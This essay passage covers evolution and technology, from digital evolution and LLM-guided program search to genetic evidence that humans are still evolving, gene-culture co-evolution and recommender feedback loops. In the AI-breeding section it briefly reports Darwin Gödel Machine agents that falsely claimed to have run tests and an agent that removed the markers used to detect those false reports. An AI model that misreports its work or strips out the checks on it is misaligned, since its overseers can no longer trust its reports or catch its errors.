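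A third group of researchers blames goals for the stalling. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze with dead ends. Only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze when they selected the robots that finished nearest the exit, compared with 39 of 40 when they selected robots for ending up somewhere new. A robot close to the exit may be stuck behind a wall, so distance to the exit was a misleading measure of progress. Misleading goals may explain failures in systems with targets, but Tierra also stalled, and it had no target.

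Nobody has settled the matter, and the answer may involve all three. Avida's power law means that fitness can keep rising in a system that produces little that is strikingly new. Lenski's rising fitness curve is therefore not enough to show that his bacteria will keep evolving new abilities like the use of citrate.

### Programs that AI improves

Large language models could help with the shortage of novelty, because they can propose changes to a program that random mutation would almost never produce. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, relies on this ability. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (software that scores results). Language models then write altered versions of the program, the evaluator ranks them, and the best become the parents of the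 next versions.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by about 1 per cent. This is a small example of the feedback loop Good described, far below the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

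The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and his opponents discussed, applies a similar method to coding agents, programs that direct a language model to work on software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that its agents' scores rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents rewrote their own code but not the language model they relied on, and they could not change the procedure that stores agents and chooses parents.

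Several successors loosen these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Results from Lenski's experiment suggest why this could help. The population with the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 seemed to have the most room to improve, yet it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations. Engineers can test which lineages keep improving and choose parents from those.

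Another successor, Hyperagents, also allows changes to the procedure for modifying agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes such systems as "fully open-ended" and credits them with gains in several fields. That label is premature because higher scores do not show that a system will keep producing novelty.

Other researchers have used the method on narrower problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, uses it to study how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones without forming certain patterns. Such problems suit the method because a computer can check each answer. In broader scientific fields, *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can hold back progress.

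All these systems resemble breeding more than natural selection, and belong with what Müller and colleagues call breeder conditions. AlphaEvolve's programs multiply the way a variety of wheat does when a farmer likes the harvest and sows more of it, rather than by copying themselves. In Tierra, a program multiplied only if it could get itself copied, whether or not anyone liked the result.

Breeding for a fixed goal can run out of improvements, whereas natural selection need not. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes some minimum number of multiplications, and a program that reaches this minimum cannot reduce the number further. Similarly, a benchmark score cannot rise above 100 per cent. Breeding can also produce something the breeder did not want. When developers tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one agent removed the markers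 used to detect false reports.

### From flasks to people

Lenski's bacteria have shown no sign of reaching a limit to improvement in 82,500 generations in a nearly constant environment. That many human generations, at 27 years each, would take more than two million years, several times as long as our species has existed. Human environments change within a lifetime, so there is little reason to think our species is close to a biological endpoint.

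People evolve much more slowly than the bacteria in the flasks. Each flask holds several hundred million cells, which reproduce asexually and produce a huge number of new mutations every day. Even if people could adapt in 1,000 generations, as the bacteria short of nitrogen did, it would take them 27,000 years. Natural selection on human genes could continue indefinitely and still have almost no effect on what happens by 2045.

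The digital experiments are further from human life, since their programs have no childhood, culture or plans. Winfield concludes that evolving robots are useful for testing particular ideas in biology but of limited use for its deepest questions. In one of his examples, three swimming robots evolved for ten generations. That was enough to study whether a stiffer backbone helps a fish swim, but a society contains millions of people who can see where a trend is going and decide to change it.

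Breeding programs work quickly because an evaluator can score each attempt soon after it appears. A government that wanted to direct human evolution this way would first need agreement on what to score. It would then have to wait decades for each generation to grow up, and by then its citizens might want something else.

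## Genetic evidence that humans are still evolving

Lenski's bacteria kept adapting, but some biologists have concluded that medicine, contraception and central heating have stopped human evolution, or nearly stopped it. Geneticists can now test this by checking whether people with particular genetic variants have more children, and by comparing the DNA of living people with that of people who died thousands of years ago.

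### Why some biologists thought it had stopped

*Has Human Evolution Stopped?* (Templeton, 2010) quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as saying that there had been "no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years". In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Gould said that successful species in general stay stable for long periods and change mainly when a new species branches off. Other biologists argue that culture shields humans from some natural selection. For example, a tribe that moves north can sew warm coats rather than wait for selection to favour stockier bodies.

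UPI (2008) reported the British geneticist Steve Jones's view that human evolution appeared to have ended. Jones (2015), in *Is Human Evolution Over?*, limited this claim to the developed world "for the time being". He accepts that selection changed skin colour and the ability to digest milk within the last few thousand years. But in England and Wales, the share of children who survived to the age of 21 rose from 35 per cent in 1601 to 58 per cent in 1801 and 99 per cent in 2001. If nearly everyone survives, deaths in childhood can no longer favour some genes over others.

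Jones adds that fewer men now become fathers late in life. Sperm cells come from a long series of cell divisions, each of which can introduce a mutation, so older fathers pass on more mutations. The decline in older fathers affects the supply of variation less than he suggests. Family studies have found that each extra year of a father's age adds only one or two mutations to a child's total, which Kun (2023), in *Is there still evolution in the human population?*, puts at about 70. With 140 million births a year, that makes nearly 10 billion new mutations. Templeton calculates that in a population of billions, almost every possible change to a single letter of DNA occurs in at least one person in each generation.

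Jones also argues that travel has joined small, isolated populations into large ones, where chance has less effect on how common a gene is. He is right about chance, but selection is more effective in a large population because a slightly helpful variant is less likely to disappear by chance. Mixing also changes the genetic make-up of each local population, which counts as evolution by the traditional definition.

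The argument from culture has a similar gap, because culture protects people from old surroundings but also creates new ones. Early farming, for example, spread malaria in parts of Africa, and selection then favoured genes that protect against it. Kun adds that medicine protects only those who can get it. Billions of people were still waiting for a COVID-19 vaccine months after the first became available.

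### Selection through family size

Even if everyone lived to 90, selection could continue through inherited differences that affect family size. Geneticists measure how much selection is possible by dividing the variance in the number of descendants by the square of the average. The part of this measure due to deaths before adulthood is the number of people who die divided by the number who survive. On Jones's figures, that part fell from 1.9 in 1601 to 0.01 in 2001.

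Differences in family size are harder to eliminate. Suppose that of 100 women who all reach old age, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 35 have two, 15 have three and 10 have four. The average is 1.75 and the variance 1.49, which gives a figure of 0.49, almost fifty times the contribution from deaths in 2001. The room for selection has shrunk, as Jones says, and he reports that it halved in the Gambia within 25 or 30 years. But some remains, and how much selection happens depends on whether people with larger families differ genetically from the rest.

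Animal breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between a trait's average in the whole population and its average among the parents, counting each parent once for every child. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add up. *R* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

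Suppose a population has equal numbers of women who are 158, 163 and 168 centimetres tall, and these groups have an average of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 children respectively. The women's average height is 163 centimetres, but counting each mother once per child gives 162.83, so the selection differential, *S*, is −0.17 centimetres. If heritability is 0.8 and fathers show the same pattern, the next generation will be 0.13 centimetres shorter on average. After ten generations the difference would be 1.3 centimetres, even if nobody died young.

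The equation can give a wrong prediction if something other than genes links height to family size. If childhood illness made some women both shorter and less fertile, taller women would have more children, but the next generation would not be taller as a result. Heritability can also change when diets or schools change, so a forecast over ten generations is much less reliable than one over a single generation.

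### The women of Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, used its records to measure how women's traits were related to the number of children they had. The sample contained 2,238 women past menopause, who would have no more children. The team also estimated how strongly the traits were inherited and which tended to be inherited together, because selection on one trait can change another.

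They predicted that the women's descendants would have lower cholesterol and blood pressure. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they also predicted that after ten generations the descendants would be about an inch shorter and two pounds heavier, have their first child five months earlier and reach menopause ten months later.

These are predictions for women from one town, and nobody has observed the changes. Instead of falling, American women's average age at first birth rose by about six years between 1970 and 2023, as more of them studied and worked for longer. Selection may still favour genes for earlier motherhood, but its predicted effect is tiny compared with the effect of changes in how people live.

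Selection can act faster where couples do not limit how many children they have. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population in which women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years, a change researchers attributed to natural selection. This rate of decline was roughly fifteen times that predicted for Framingham.

But modern conditions have not removed this kind of selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on when people have children was only slightly weaker than in pre-industrial societies, and was generally strongest among the least educated parents. This counts against Jones's view, because Estonia's population had access to modern medicine for much of the century.

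### Schooling and family size in Iceland

The Icelandic company deCODE genetics has DNA from a large part of the country's population and a nearly complete family tree for it. Kong, Frigge and colleagues used both in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017) to look for selection on a polygenic score. Such a score adds up the effects of very many genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in other studies. The score in this case explained only 3.74 per cent of the differences in how long Icelanders stayed in education.

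Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, those with higher scores had slightly fewer children. Each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women with higher scores also had their first child later. When the researchers excluded births to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score no longer predicted family size.

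Mothers had 2.84 children on average and passed half their genes to each, so their expected contribution to the change in the average score is (−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84, or −0.015 standard deviations per generation. After adding the fathers' share and allowing for later births, Kong and colleagues expected the average score to fall by 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

They could compare this calculation with the measured change. Among people born since 1940, the average score had fallen by 0.0122 standard deviations per decade, which agrees with the calculation within the margin of error. They left older people out of this comparison because those with low scores were more likely to have died before the company collected its samples, which would have made the decline look steeper than it was. Because the two methods agree, this is stronger evidence than the Framingham forecast.

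Keeping people at school longer is only one way the variants affect family size. Among women who all had the minimum ten years of education, those with higher scores still tended to have fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead, but they did not measure this. They also stress that the pattern depends on the society and could weaken or reverse in another.

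Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people in Britain. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* likewise found selection against scores associated with more schooling. Among older parents in the British data, however, the same scores predicted more children, so a change in when people have children could alter or even reverse selection within a generation.

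### Ancient DNA

Studies of living people cover at most a few generations. To study a longer period, Akbari, Perry and colleagues from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), they tested whether each of 9.7 million variants became steadily more or less common than people's ancestry would predict.

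The team found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably favoured one variant over another, mostly within the last 10,000 years. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found at most about twenty. One variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years, presumably because it helped people resist an infection. Another variant rose to about 9 per cent and then fell to 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years, perhaps because it leaves people who carry two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis.

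Gould was therefore wrong about the last 40,000 years, at least if he meant any kind of genetic change. Reversals like the one involving tuberculosis also fit badly with the idea that evolution has a goal.

Most of these changes were slow. For the typical variant on the list, people with two copies left about 0.9 per cent more descendants than people with none. At that rate, a variant takes about 5,500 years to go from 10 to 20 per cent of the population's gene copies. Steady selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of all the changes in how common variants were. Chance, migration and selection that kept changing direction mattered much more.

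The acceleration reported in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* is less certain than the finding of selection itself. If selection had always been this strong and steady, many more variants would have become universal in one population and absent from another. Akbari and colleagues think the simplest explanation for why this didn't happen is that selection often changes direction. They suggest that selection may also have intensified as people took up farming and lived closer together, and found stronger selection on immunity in the Bronze Age than before farming.

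The number 479 also depends on the method. The raw test exaggerated the evidence for selection, so the team set a stricter threshold, at the point where raising it further no longer made the variants that passed more likely to affect a known trait. Only 18 of the 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had identified outside one group of immune genes passed. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 signals of selection. Its sample was smaller and more spread out, which makes selection harder to detect. Both studies found selection, but they differ in how much they could identify.

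### What polygenic scores can get wrong

Polygenic scores are more open to doubt than single variants, because many small errors can add up to an apparent trend. For example, people in the north of a country might be taller because they eat better, and a variant with no effect on height might happen to be more common there. A study that didn't account for this would count it as a variant for height. If northerners later moved south, the average "height score" in the south would rise even without selection. Geneticists call such differences in how common variants are between groups population structure.

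Height shows how much population structure can distort the results. Before correcting for it, Akbari and colleagues found a change over time in the genetic score for height that chance alone would almost never produce. After the correction, they found no significant change. Other scores still showed a change after the correction. Over ten thousand years, the scores for body fat and schizophrenia fell by about 1 and 0.74 standard deviations, respectively, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63.

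The team checked the schooling result using variants identified in East Asian studies, since population structure there is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and found the same trend. Studies that compare members of the same family also supported the result, but only weakly, because they had far fewer participants.

Even a genuine trend does not show which trait selection favoured. Ancient farmers had no schools, and many of the variants associated with schooling are also linked to a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people stored fat, or on something nobody has measured. The genetic scores for schooling and intelligence tests rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and the rise does not establish that people became more intelligent.

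The Icelandic decline is about sixteen times as fast as the ancient rise in the schooling score. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores, but it still counts against the idea that modern life has stopped selection, since the more recent change is faster.

### Contraception, embryo screening and gene editing

Contraception changes which traits lead to large families. Fertility and age at marriage largely determine how many children a couple has without it, but when couples use contraception, their desire for children and how reliably they use it matter more. If genes influence these traits even slightly, selection can act on them. In 2021 some 870 million women used modern contraceptives, by United Nations estimates, but their families still varied in size.

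Embryo screening lets parents select embryos directly by their genes. Clinics have tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene since 1990. By 2025 several American companies were also selling polygenic scores that estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases and, in some cases, its future height or intelligence. British clinics may not select embryos by these scores. Screening requires in vitro fertilisation, which accounts for under 3 per cent of American births.

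Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, explain that Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder intends to change a breed, from unconscious selection. The only attempt he knew of to apply methodical selection to people was by Frederick William I of Prussia, who made his tallest soldiers marry tall women, but this was too small and brief to have much effect. Parents who screen embryos also select deliberately, but usually for the sake of one child and without a plan for the population.

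If a couple choose the highest-scoring of five embryos, the child's score will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the five. If one child in a hundred were chosen this way, the population's average score would rise by about 0.008 standard deviations per generation, less than a third of the Icelandic decline. If every child were, the rise in one generation would exceed ten thousand years of change in the ancient schooling score. The traits would change much less, because the scores predict them poorly. For a score as weak as the Icelandic one, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations corresponds to only 0.16 standard deviations of schooling.

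Heritable gene editing adds variation instead of choosing among existing embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The frequency of a natural variant that disables the same gene rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in West Eurasia between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, according to Akbari and colleagues.

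Editing could in principle give a child that variant in a day, but an edited gene spreads only if its carriers have more children than other people or if more parents choose the same edit. Many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique. At the start of 2026, heritable editing was still a proposal rather than a medical practice.

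None of these techniques ends evolution. If every parent chose the same genes, inherited differences could eventually disappear, but new mutations would keep creating more unless doctors removed those mutations too.

### Evolution in other species

Every other species is also evolving, and some evolve quickly enough to affect people within months, for example by becoming resistant to drugs. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to the antibiotics used against it. HIV can become resistant within a single patient, so doctors prescribe several drugs at once. Templeton points out that one person carries so many copies of the virus that almost every possible single mutation occurs.

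Even if human genes never changed again, people would still have to deal with the evolution of other species. Kun notes, for instance, that malaria parasites have evolved variants that can cause severe disease even in people protected by the sickle-cell gene. An AI that designed antibiotics would help people fight infections, but every new drug would favour the microbes that could survive it.

### Slow genes and fast machines

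Defenders of the singularity can accept all this evidence. Bernal, Moravec and Kurzweil argued that genes change too slowly to compete with technology, which can be true even if humans are still evolving, and the measurements support them. The fairest comparison is between genetic and cultural effects on the same trait, and even there the cultural effects are much larger.

| Trait | Effect of selection | Effect of changes in how people live |
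|---|---|---|
| Height | About 2.5 cm shorter in ten generations (forecast, Framingham) | Over 11 cm taller since 1900 (Japan) |
| Age at first birth | 5 months earlier in ten generations (forecast, Framingham) | About 6 years later, 1970 to 2023 (United States) |
| IQ scores | At most about 0.3 points lower per decade (estimate, Iceland) | 3 points higher per decade, 1932 to 1978 |

The Japanese figure comes from Why Evolution Is True's *Are we still evolving?* (2010), which attributes the gain to better food and medical care. The IQ estimate is the least certain in the table. Kong and colleagues got only 0.04 points per decade from the score itself, and reached 0.3 by assuming that the variants the score misses behave the same way. deCODE genetics noted that schooling had increased for decades while the variants associated with it became rarer.

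The contrast with computers is even greater. In one human generation of 29 years, selection of the strength typically found in the ancient DNA would raise a variant's frequency from 10 per cent to 10.04 per cent. In the same 29 years, computing would become about 22,000 times cheaper at Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years. METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete is now growing tenfold in a year. If machines surpass people at almost everything by 2045, natural selection will have had less than one generation to change us.

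Deliberate genetic change could be faster than natural selection, but it would still be slow compared with changing software. A child born from a screened embryo in 2027 would be 18 in 2045. Researchers would need decades to learn whether a genetic change had the effect they wanted, whereas they can test a new version of a program the day they write it. Editing genes in adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but changes that did not reach eggs or sperm would not be inherited.

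Selection has therefore not ended in humans or other species. The claim that biology is losing its place as the main source of new complexity could still be true, but the slowness of genetic change is no basis for dating that loss. Before computers existed, better food was already making Japanese people taller far faster than selection could have.

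## The record of humans and tools changing each other

Many technologies besides food technology have changed human bodies. Some writers use this history to support a more modest rival to the singularity, arguing that technology has been part of human evolution from the beginning, so there is no reason to expect one moment when machines take over from biology. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe intelligence as "escaping the constraints of biology" in a continuous process that began with the first toolmakers about 2.5 million years ago. They suggest that people who lived through the Scientific Revolution may have felt much as we do now.

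The claim is that humans and tools co-evolved, meaning that each changed the conditions under which the other evolved. To support it, researchers need to find changes in human bodies that followed changes in technology, and rule out other causes. This is much easier for dairy farming than for the oldest tools.

### Stone tools, cooking and the body

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, although some archaeologists doubt that they came from the layer that was dated. Human hands suit such work well because the thumb is long compared with the fingers, and a small projection on the middle finger's palm bone braces that bone against the wrist during a hard grip. The oldest known bone with this projection, also from Kenya, is about 1.4 million years old. Tools therefore seem to have come before the projection, and selection could then have favoured people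 whose hands were better at using them.

Hand fossils are rare, however, and the fingers may have shortened for another reason. Many of the same genes control fingers and toes, so selection for short toes, which help with walking and running, could have shortened the fingers too. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, apparently made stone tools with wrists much like an ape's. Tool use probably helped shape the human hand, but nobody can say how much.

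Cooking makes food easier to digest, so people who cook can manage with a smaller gut. The human gut weighs about 60 per cent of what biologists expect in a primate of our size. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood list a shortened gut among the changes that evolved alongside cooking and food processing. They also list the shrunken appendix, which is a weaker example because chimpanzees have an appendix and do not cook.

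The timing is uncertain. Smaller teeth appeared with *Homo erectus* nearly two million years ago, but the oldest widely accepted traces of fire in an inhabited cave are about a million years old, and hearths became common only in the last 400,000 years. Guts do not fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from ribs and hips. People may also have started to need smaller guts before anyone cooked, because slicing meat and pounding roots with stones makes them easier to eat.

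The evidence that people today depend on cooking is clearer. In a German study of people who ate mostly raw food, about 30 per cent of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating.

### How dairying changed adult digestion

Milk contains lactose, a sugar that the body can absorb only after the enzyme lactase splits it. Babies make plenty of lactase, but in most people, as in other mammals, the lactase gene becomes much less active after weaning. Lactose then reaches the large intestine undigested, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, about a third of people can drink milk throughout their lives without these symptoms.

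1. **People began using milk.** They domesticated cattle, sheep and goats in the Near East around 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Andrew Sherratt thought they kept these animals only for meat until the fourth millennium BC. As *The Interrelationships between Lactose Intolerance and the Modern Dairy Industry* explains, milk fat in older pottery contradicts him.
2. **Most adults could not yet digest it.** Ancient DNA shows that the main European variant for digesting milk was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, as Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) note in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*. These farmers could still eat cheese, because most of the lactose drains away with the whey.
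3. **A mutation became useful.** The European variant is a change to a single letter of DNA about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene, and it keeps the gene active in adults. One copy is enough. Without a supply of fresh milk, it would have given its carriers little or no advantage.
4. **Selection spread it.** Carriers who lived among dairy animals had more descendants than their neighbours, and the variant became common.
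5. **The same thing happened elsewhere.** *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* lists four other variants near the same place, found in Arab and African populations. Chance might make one such variant common, but it is unlikely to have done so repeatedly among people who kept dairy animals.

The fourth step required strong selection. Suppose the variant starts at 1 per cent of a population's gene copies, and its carriers leave 3 per cent more descendants than other people. It would then take about 190 generations, a little over 5,000 years, to reach 50 per cent. Three quarters of people would then have at least one copy, which is close to the share in Germany and Austria today. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, the same rise would take more than 15,000 years, which is longer than people have kept dairy animals.

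In niche construction, organisms alter their surroundings and so change how selection acts on them. A beaver's dam creates a pond, for example, and selection then favours beavers that live well in ponds. Early dairy farmers also changed how selection acted on them, but they learned dairying from one another.

In gene-culture co-evolution, customs affect people's genes, and genes also affect which customs people keep. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, count milk as an example and suggest that past evolution may still limit where people produce it. The evidence that genes affect customs is weaker, since people used milk for thousands of years before many of them could digest it.

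Dairying made selection for adult lactose digestion possible, but it does not always lead to the same genetic result. *Precision nutrition across climates* reports that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy but generally cannot digest lactose as adults. Fermentation removes some of the lactose before they eat, and gut bacteria may help with the rest. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk Europeans used poorly explained when the variant spread. They proposed that selection was strongest during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill.

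Dairy farming is good evidence that a technology can change human genes. But for humans and AI to shape each other at the pace of software, people would have to adapt faster than genes can change.

### Tools as memory outside the body

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan described a faster kind of inheritance in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65). Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands for tools, and their mouths, no longer needed for grasping, became free for speech. People then gradually moved functions outside the body. Blades replaced teeth for cutting, animals and engines did work that muscles had done, and writing stored some of what the brain had to remember. A group's knowledge could therefore grow without any change in its members' bodies. Leroi-Gourhan was uneasy about where this might lead, and imagined toothless humans who lay down all day and pressed buttons with what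 was left of their hands.

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler built on this in *Technics and Time*, whose first volume appeared in 1994. A flint tool bears traces of the movements that made it, so someone born centuries later can learn from it. Stiegler called this "epiphylogenesis", meaning that life continues to evolve by means other than life. He argued that humans and tools made each other possible, rather than humans existing first and inventing tools afterwards. The Lomekwi tools fit this view well, since they are about half a million years older than the oldest known fossil of the genus *Homo*. Stiegler also warned that people lose skills when machines take them over.

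Both accounts explain how technology can accumulate much faster than genes change. They are hard to test because almost any invention can count as a function moved outside the body. They also leave open whether knowledge stored outside the body will always need human readers, now that machines can learn from it too.

### Minds that extend into tools

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and claimed that some tools are part of the mind itself. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so turning it on the screen does some of what they would otherwise do in their heads.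 If a brain implant did the same thing, most people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it something else just because it happens outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers then applied this to beliefs. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as another person would recall it from memory, and goes there. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. Gertler calls this the more contentious part of the argument. The philosophers Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert have objected that a tool may affect someone's thinking without being part of it.

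Clark and Chalmers also suggest that the brain evolved to rely on outside help. A fish swims efficiently partly by using swirls in the water, some of which it makes with its own tail. People may use words in a similar way, and language may have evolved partly for that purpose. This suggestion does not depend on who is right about Otto, since selection can favour brains that use tools well whether or not those tools are part of the mind. The practical consequences may not depend on that dispute either. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting an AI system someone relies on to think needs a justification even if the system is only a support and not part of the person's mind.

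According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Andy Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, arguing in a 2025 paper with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes that some language models increasingly resemble extended minds. These models look up documents in an outside store before they answer, much as Otto consults his notebook. But for a tool to be part of the mind, its user should also accept its contents automatically, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* identifies automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI fail. A careful user checks what a model writes, treating it more like an adviser than a memory.

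Another difference is that Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a company trains a chatbot and can change it overnight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* therefore prefers the term "AI extenders" for such tools, and warns that users may lose abilities, become dependent or be manipulated. New Scientist reports that Clark worries power cuts or cyberattacks could suddenly deprive people of services they rely on to think.

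### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, who redrew Kurzweil's chart of milestones, calls technology as a whole the "technium" in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He describes it as a system in which inventions depend on one another and make further inventions possible. Power stations built for electric light, for example, also made electric motors worth selling. Kelly argues that the system has tendencies nobody chose, such as one towards greater variety and specialisation.

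Much of Kelly's evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office on 14 February 1876. Kelly thinks some kind of telephone was bound to appear by then, although people could still choose its design and the rules for its use.

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that a technology had become possible, but a society may not develop every technology it could. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there is known to have built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. What people did with an invention depended on their surroundings, which supports the idea of mutual influence better than that of a fixed direction.

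### Culture as the faster inheritance

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, whose article appeared in the journal *BioScience* in 2025, argue that culture is replacing genes as the main human inheritance. They compare the two by dividing the breeder's equation by the length of a generation, *G*:

rate of change = *h*²*S*/*G*

For genes, *G* is the average age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be a few minutes. If heritability (*h*²) and the selection differential (*S*) are equal, a custom passed on once a year changes 25 times as fast as a gene passed on every 25 years. Waring and Wood also expect *S* to be larger for many customs, because people can choose whom they imitate but can't choose their parents.

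They divide the process into three stages. In the first, selection favours the ability to learn from others. In the second, genes and culture change together, as they did with milk. In the third, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Milk also illustrates this last stage, since many people who cannot digest it now buy lactose-free products or take lactase pills. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives eyeglasses and caesarean sections as further examples.

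People depend on what others have taught them. Henrich (2023) describes 27 Americans who set out across Panama in 1854 after ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced frontiersmen, but before long they could not find food in a forest where the Cuna lived.

The claim that culture leaves genes only a small role is less secure. The DNA studies found that selection on human genes continues, and cultural solutions can cause genetic change. Waring and Wood note that women born by caesarean are more likely to need one when they give birth, so the operation may make the genes behind difficult births more common.

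Their proposed index is also flawed, because it can fall as culture becomes more important. It divides the share of differences between people that culture explains by the share that culture and genes explain together. If culture explains 20 per cent and genes 30 per cent, the index is 0.4, and they expect it to rise towards 1. But suppose a country gave every child equally good schooling. Schools would then explain none of the differences in reading, and the index would fall, although children would depend on schools as much as before.

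### How AI might alter human selection

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, asked in a 2024 paper how AI might affect human genes, and he summarises his answer in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He compares humans and AI to two species that each supply something the other needs. Brooks thinks human brains have already shrunk because writing and shared knowledge left each person with less to remember. If AI takes over more of the remembering, brains may shrink further, which would make births safer.

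Such partnerships can also become parasitic. Social media began as a useful way to keep in touch, Brooks writes, but many users now lose sleep and time with other people because of it. If these losses affect who has children, selection could favour people who resist these systems. AI companions might make people warier of strangers online, or more content to live alone.

Brooks stresses that all this is speculative, and the prediction about brains is especially doubtful. Researchers disagree about whether brains have shrunk in recent millennia, let alone why. Selection would also have to favour people with smaller brains, and caesarean sections have weakened one of the advantages he mentions. AI companions could have a faster effect if they caused large differences in family size, but genetic change would still take many generations.

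### Feedback between people and recommender systems

People and software already change each other much faster than this. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, study recommender systems, the programs that suggest what to watch, buy or read. Developers train these programs on users' choices, and the programs' suggestions then influence what users choose next. Librarians and friends have always made recommendations, but they could not record the choices of millions of people and adjust their advice to each person.

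Small differences can grow in such a loop. In a simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a program sends police wherever it predicts the most crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime rates, but one happens to have 11 recorded crimes and the other 10. Officers go to the first and find more crimes there, which makes the program more likely to send them back. Eventually the districts' records differ greatly, even though their crime rates are the same.

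Researchers rarely observe the whole feedback loop on real platforms. The available data usually record what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and companies seldom say how often they retrain their systems. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results often contradict one another because studies use different data and methods.

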